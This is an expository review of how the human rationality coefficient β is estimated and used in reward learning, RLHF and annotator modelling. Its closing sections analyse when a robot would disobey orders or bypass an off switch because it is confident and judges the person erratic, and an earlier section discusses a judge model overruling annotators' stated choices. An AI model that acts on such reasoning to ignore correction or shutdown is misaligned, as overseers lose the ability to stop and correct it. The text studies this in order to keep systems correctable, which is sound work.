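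In a third test, the default again overestimated every type, but comparisons were the most reliable. Correct selection mattered a lot, and wrong interpretation did more damage than in the main test. All three results fit the explanation that selection matters when the default leads to the wrong type of question, and interpretation matters when the default overestimates the type the system asks for. Three configurations in a small grid are too few to show how often each case would arise in practice.

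### The user study

Ghosal and colleagues also tested real people in the same kind of grid. Seven participants, aged 21 to 58, saw five reward functions on a screen and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. For each reward function, they fitted β̂ to the person's feedback on the other four and then tried to infer the fifth. That gave five trials per person and 35 in all.

They deliberately made demonstrations hard. The grid ran at six steps per second, and if the participant pressed no key, the marker kept sliding in its last direction. Comparisons had no time limit. The screen showed both paths and how many steps each took on each colour, so a participant could work out the better path by multiplying and adding.

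Fitting β̂ worked better than using the default of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for active learning with both types (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit in active learning would make sense if the fitted system relied more on comparisons. The study is also a fair test of whether fitting works when errors are not random, because a late keypress makes the marker overshoot in a predictable direction.

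The p-values overstate the evidence because they come from paired t-tests that treat all 35 trials as independent. Each person contributed five trials, and any two of a person's β̂ estimates share three quarters of their calibration data. The active learning result might well remain significant under a stricter analysis, but the demonstration result might not. All participants also gave demonstrations before comparisons, so they had more practice with the task when they made the comparisons.

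The difference in difficulty was part of the design, so the study cannot show how large such differences usually are, only that fitting can detect and exploit a large one. The result might have been reversed if the grid had been slower and the comparisons had not included step counts.

Ghosal and colleagues also did not account for the time and effort of answering questions, as they acknowledge. A demonstration took at most about four seconds (25 steps at six steps per second), while a careful comparison could easily take longer. A ranking by information per second might therefore differ from one by information per question. Bıyık and colleagues had already proposed subtracting a penalty for each question from its expected information gain, and stopping when the result is negative for every question. The designer then has to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth. If β̂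 is too high, the system becomes confident too early and may stop asking too soon.

### Later work with several feedback types

More recent papers combine more types of feedback, but they do not estimate β from people. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulates six types: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar situations, and preferences between such descriptions. Its baseline assumes perfect feedback (β = ∞), and it then adds random noise to all six types on a common scale.

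The same noise level affected the feedback types differently. In two simulated walking tasks, the rewards learned from descriptions stayed fairly close to the true reward, while those learned from ratings and comparisons deteriorated more. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final behaviour, especially with corrections. These results don't show how much noise people actually produce with each type, and Metz and colleagues call for human studies to measure this.

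They trained a separate reward model on each feedback type and averaged the predictions, in one version giving less weight to models with more uncertain predictions. The combination matched the best single type in one walking task but did no better than the average single type in the other. This kind of uncertainty is a poor substitute for β, because a model's predictions can have very low uncertainty even when the person it learned from is unreliable.

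Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, instead infer a single reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together, with a separate likelihood for each type. The coefficients in such a model determine how much weight each type gets. Baur and colleagues set these coefficients by hand, although they present not having to choose the weights by hand as an advantage of their method. They use β = 5 for comparisons, and for demonstrations β = 10 in grids and 5 elsewhere. They note that one could infer these values instead. All their feedback is simulated, so in the main experiments the assumed values are correct by construction.

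They also tested what happens when the learner assumes the wrong β. In one test, they generated comparisons with β = 0.01 while the learner assumed 5. In another, they generated demonstrations with β = 0.1 while the learner assumed 10. In two grid worlds, the learner using all four feedback types kept 90% of its normal performance when the comparisons were noisier than assumed, but only 38% and 50% when the demonstrations were. These are rough averages over ten runs, with standard errors of up to 17 points.

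Bad demonstrations caused this loss even though the learner had only one demonstration, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. A likely reason is that errors in 64 nearly random comparisons largely cancel out, while the learner treats the whole series of actions in its single demonstration as almost certainly right and has no second demonstration to contradict it. Adding other types of feedback therefore does not reliably correct for an overestimated β.

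*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher who knows the true reward and selects feedback to convey it. The paper takes β to infinity, so every piece of feedback rules out some rewards completely, and it leaves noisy human feedback to future work.

Larian and colleagues find that, even without noise, the best type of feedback depends on how much there is. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations leave the smallest set of possible rewards, because each one implies that the chosen actions beat all the alternatives along the way. Comparisons leave the smallest set when feedback is unlimited, because they can also rank two mediocre trajectories that no good demonstrator would produce. The result also depends on which questions the teacher asks. In a grid with lava, randomly chosen stops were more informative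 than randomly chosen comparisons, because the stops clustered just before the lava, while two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it. Ghosal and colleagues find that the best type also changes as the person becomes more reliable, but neither paper varies both reliability and the amount of feedback.

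## Consequences for training language models and for learning human values

Chatbot developers rely heavily on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they start with a language model that already imitates good answers. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to score answers in a way that explains the annotators' choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

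Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard loss for a reward model. If an annotator prefers answer A to answer B, it is

loss = −log [exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))]

The fraction is the noisy-choice model with β left out, so the loss assumes β̂ = 1 for every annotator and every prompt.

A different constant, the penalty strength λ, appears in the reinforcement learning step. There the language model maximises its average reward minus λ times its KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty discourages strange answers that the reward model overrates. Many papers also write λ as β, but β describes the annotators, while λ is the developer's choice. The best model under this objective satisfies

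P_tuned(answer) ∝ P_start(answer) × exp(r(answer) / λ)

### One wrong value for everyone

With unlimited data, the standard loss makes the reward model reproduce how often people chose each answer, provided that some reward function can do so. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this. If all annotators share the same β, a wrong β̂ then only rescales the reward, as it does for Milli and colleagues' maximum-likelihood robot:

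learned gap = (β / β̂) × true gap

If the true β is 0.5 but the loss uses 1, every learned reward gap is half its true size. The tuned model depends only on the reward divided by λ, so setting λ = 0.1 has the same effect as setting λ = 0.2 with the true reward. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and one is better by 0.3. The developer expects odds of 20 to 1 on the better answer but gets 4.5 to 1. Halving λ to 0.05 fully corrects the error. A developer who tries several values of λ and keeps the best may make this correction without knowing the error existed.

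Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It writes the reward gap as λ times a difference in log-probabilities, so β̂ and λ appear in the choice rule only as the product β̂ × λ.

The grid experiments are therefore weak evidence about how a uniform error in β̂ affects RLHF. Unlike the learners that Ghosal and colleagues tested, a reward model can use any reward scale, usually trains on many thousands of comparisons, and gives a single best-fitting estimate, so it can compensate for a wrong β̂ by rescaling its rewards. This makes the advice to underestimate β much less relevant to RLHF. A wrong β̂ may still do some harm if each pair has only one label and the network is large enough to memorise the mistaken labels. The argument about ratios between coefficients also applies to RLHF, because it doesn't depend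 on the size of the task. However, data from seven people judging coloured tiles can't establish how much reliability varies among people who judge chatbot answers.

### Differences between topics and annotators

Suppose annotators have β = 2 when they compare recipes and β = 0.2 when they compare tax advice. With β̂ = 1, the reward model learns a true reward gap of 1 as a gap of 2 for recipes and 0.2 for tax advice. If λ = 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the tuned model gives the better recipe 88% of the time but the better tax advice only 55% of the time. Changing λ scales the effect of both learned gaps on the tuned model's log-odds by the same factor, so the tenfold difference remains.

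The reward model still ranks the answers correctly within each topic. But it can rank them wrongly if annotators judge some qualities of an answer more reliably than others. Suppose they judge tone with β = 2 and accuracy with β = 0.2, and the reward model learns about each quality from pairs of answers that differ only in that quality. If one answer is better than another by 1 in accuracy and worse by 0.2 in tone, it gains 0.2 for accuracy and loses 0.4 for tone. The reward model therefore scores the better answer lower, and no value of λ can correct this.

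Pooling annotators causes another distortion. If half of them have β = 2 and half have β = 0.2, their combined choices make a true reward gap of 1 look like 0.92 and a gap of 3 look like 1.53. The apparent gaps also don't add up. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 2, the apparent gaps are 0.92 and 1.33, which sum to 2.25, but the apparent gap between A and C is 1.53. No single reward function fits all three. According to Pukdee and colleagues, the standard loss then finds the closest approximation, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. The learned reward therefore depends partly on which answers the developer chose to compare.

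One remedy is to give each annotator their own β. Liu and colleagues review several methods that do this, and note that a single number per person is still restrictive because someone can be reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others. Knowing each annotator's β would also help in assigning work. When two answers are nearly equal in quality, the information in a comparison is proportional to β², so one judgement from an annotator with β = 2 gives about as much information as 100 from an annotator with β = 0.2. Some methods in the review choose the annotator and the pair of answers together.

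*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* replaces β with a function of the annotator's profile x and estimates it together with the reward:

rationality(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ · ψ(x)

Here ψ₀ and ψ are known features of the profile, and γ is a list of coefficients to estimate. The data can separate rationality from reward because a reward gap affects everyone's choice on one pair, while rationality affects one kind of person's choices on every pair. Only the overall scale remains ambiguous, and fixing the coefficient of ψ₀ at 1 removes that ambiguity.

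The paper applies this to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Annotators aged 55 to 64 had a coefficient 0.283 above that of the baseline age group, and people somewhat familiar with language models were 0.203 above their baseline. Fluent English added only 0.009. The paper attributes these differences to rationality, but the model assumes everyone has the same reward function. A group with unusual tastes would also choose against that shared reward more often, and the model would treat this as lower rationality. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because they treat comparisons as independent even though each person supplied about 28 on average.

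It is also unclear whether modelling rationality improved the reward model. The paper's practical test compared two ways of picking the best of up to 128 answers, by the estimated reward or by a cautious lower bound on it. The lower bound did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, as judged by a separate reward model. Both methods used the same learned reward, so the test supports caution about uncertain scores but doesn't show whether a variable β helps.

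Demographic profiles may be a poor guide to individuals. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fitted a slope and an offset for each of 1,394 PRISM raters to convert a reward model's scores into that person's ratings from 0 to 100. Of six personal characteristics, only gender was significantly related to either the slope or the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. The slope is not quite β, because it also reflects how widely someone spreads their ratings. Personal calibration reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.6%, but most of that reduction came from the offsets, which cancel when a person compares two answers.

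Other proposals use annotators' behaviour instead of their profiles. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests weighting annotators by how consistent their answers are over time and when the framing or order of the options changes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) has several people label the same pair and estimates each person's reliability together with the hidden true preference. Neither method needs a known reward, so both avoid the main difficulty with calibration. But an annotator with a stable bias can still give consistent answers, and a bias that most annotators share can be mistaken for the true preference.

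### Lowering β for answers that look biased

Horter and colleagues try to deal with shared biases by setting β separately for every label. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The label's coefficient is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

In the main experiment k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so β falls from 0.95 to 0.05 as D rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

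The main dataset has about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each case to two answers, the least biased and the most biased, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to tune the language model Mistral-7B, and measured how often the tuned model chose the unbiased answer on new cases. When the judge set β, the tuned model chose the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time. When β was fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or set at random, it did so about 1.7% of the time. The untuned model scored 42.4%, and guessing would give about 50%.

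Every fixed value of β should fail, according to the rescaling argument. If three labels favor the biased answer and one goes against it, the best-fitting reward is higher for the biased answer by log(3)/β. This gap is 1.1 at β = 1 and 11 at β = 0.1, but the biased answer gets the higher reward at any β. Random values of β don't help either, because they are unrelated to which labels are wrong.

The judge can reverse the result because it gives biased and unbiased labels different values of β. When the two answers have equal scores, the three biased labels push the reward model toward the biased answer with a combined strength of 3 × β_biased, and the unbiased label pushes it the other way with strength β_unbiased. The reward model therefore learns to score the unbiased answer higher only if β_unbiased is more than three times β_biased, or more than five times at a ratio of 5:1. This fits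 the measured accuracy, which fell from 82.7% with equal numbers of biased and unbiased labels to 67.6% at 3:1 and 53.5% at 5:1.

It also explains the result of a test on a smaller dataset of 205 questions. When β depended only on the question, not on the answer the annotator chose, accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β. All the labels for a question then had the same β, so the majority answer was selected. Letting β depend on the context does not prevent errors if most people make the same mistake in that context.

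The method works, but its β is hard to interpret as a measure of rationality. In the noisy-choice model, β describes the person before they choose, but here it depends on what they chose, so the probabilities of the two possible labels may not add up to 100%. For example, if the unbiased answer is better by 1, and the two labels would get β values of 0.95 and 0.05, their probabilities are 72% and 49%, which add up to 121%. It seems more accurate to describe the method as discounting labels that the judge disagrees with.

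The judge therefore supplies the knowledge that the labels lack. Every question had the same mix of labels, so only the judge's scores could favour the unbiased answer. Horter and colleagues also used 20 correctly labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores there. Bias types on which the judge was more accurate tended to improve more (a rank correlation of 0.84). All 21 types on which it was more than 85% accurate improved by over 80 percentage points, while the four on which it was below 55% improved by at most one point. Horter and colleagues find it reassuring that a bad judge did no further damage, but the fixed-β model was already near zero and could hardly have got worse. They did not compare their method with training on the judge's preferences alone, which would be useful.

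The other major limitation is that the annotators were simulated. Real people don't choose the most biased answer exactly three times out of four, and their biases aren't labeled. A good judge may not be enough either. On the smaller dataset, the judge identified the biased answer in 98% of pairs, but the tuned model chose the unbiased one only 49.2% of the time, perhaps because it had only about 164 training questions.

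Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people explicitly said risks paternalism. They respond that they do so only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for their example of the conjunction fallacy, where people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. But it is weaker for many questions annotators face, such as how blunt a chatbot should be with someone who is grieving, because a judge could easily mistake an unusual value for a bias.

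Developers already make similar decisions less openly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses whether developers should remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers, and finds that technical reports often explain such choices only partly or not at all. Discounting an annotator's answers makes sense if they are evidence about which response is correct. But if annotators are supposed to have a say in how the model behaves, giving them a lower β takes away some of that say.

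### Orders and stop commands

A chatbot trained with RLHF does not recalculate what people want each time someone gives it an instruction. A system that did would treat the instruction as evidence of what the person wants, and would sometimes disobey. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average by acting on its posterior mean estimate of the person's preferences as by always obeying. A robot that acts on this estimate always obeys only if the person never makes mistakes. Otherwise, it gradually learns what the person wants and, in the limit, follows only the orders that fit those preferences.

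How readily the robot disobeys depends on β̂. Suppose it is 90% sure that A is better than B by 1, and 10% sure of the reverse, and the person orders B. Each order multiplies the odds on A, which start at 9 to 1, by exp(−β̂). With β̂ = 5, the robot obeys the first order. With β̂ = 1 it does not obey until the third, and with β̂ = 0.1 not until the 22nd. Ignoring the order is reasonable if the person's true β is 0.1, because they are then right only 52% of the time, but not if it is 5, because they are then right 99% of the time.

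A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate has no prior that could outweigh an order. Milli and colleagues show that it follows the first order as long as some reward in a wide enough range would make that order the best choice. They see this as an advantage over the theoretically optimal robot, whose model of the person is bound to be wrong in practice. A robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can do worse than one that always obeys. They suggest that the robot obey at first while checking whether its own inferences would nearly always have led it to follow a first order. If not, it should keep obeying.

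*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the same problem for stop commands. A robot is considering an action but is unsure of its value to the person. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and let the person decide. If the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse than the alternatives, because they stop the action only when it would do harm. If the person sometimes decides wrongly, waiting risks losing a good action.

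Suppose, as in the 90% example, that U is 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.8 on average, and waiting is worth the person's chance of deciding correctly minus 0.1. Waiting is better only if the person is right more than 90% of the time, which requires a β̂ above 2.2. With β̂ = 1, waiting is worth 0.63, so the robot bypasses the switch. It waits with β̂ = 5, because waiting is then worth 0.89. If the robot had started with even odds between the two values of U, it would have waited at any β̂ above 0.

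For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general condition. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(overruled)

The slope is how fast the person's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and P(overruled) is the chance that they reject the robot's best guess. A robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain, and more reason to bypass the switch when it has a strong opinion and the person is erratic. Designers sometimes want the switch bypassed, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also concludes that a robot has reason to bypass the switch when it is too certain of what an irrational person wants.

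This complicates the advice to underestimate β. A low β̂ keeps a system from learning too much from human mistakes, but it also makes the system less responsive to correction. Whether the second effect matters depends on where the system's confidence comes from. Suppose a robot starts with even odds on an action and gains all its confidence from one person's earlier choices, with n more for the action than against it. The odds on the action are then exp(n × β̂) to 1, and a stop command from the same person multiplies them by exp(−β̂). If n is 2 or more, the robot still favours the action whatever β̂ is, because lowering β̂ weakens the earlier feedback and the stop command equally.

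The danger comes from confidence that does not depend on β̂, such as confidence from a strong prior set by the designer. Ghosal and colleagues' simulations could not show this danger, because their learners began with no preference among the candidate rewards and never had to decide whether to accept a correction. A designer could reduce the danger by keeping the prior weak, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful.

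The designer could also use a separate, higher β̂ for stop commands. With a β̂ of 0.5 for comparisons and 5 for stop commands, one stop command would outweigh up to nine comparisons with the same reward gap. This model is accurate if people are that reliable when they issue stop commands. If they are less reliable, the designer accepts some unnecessary stops in exchange for a system that is easier to correct.
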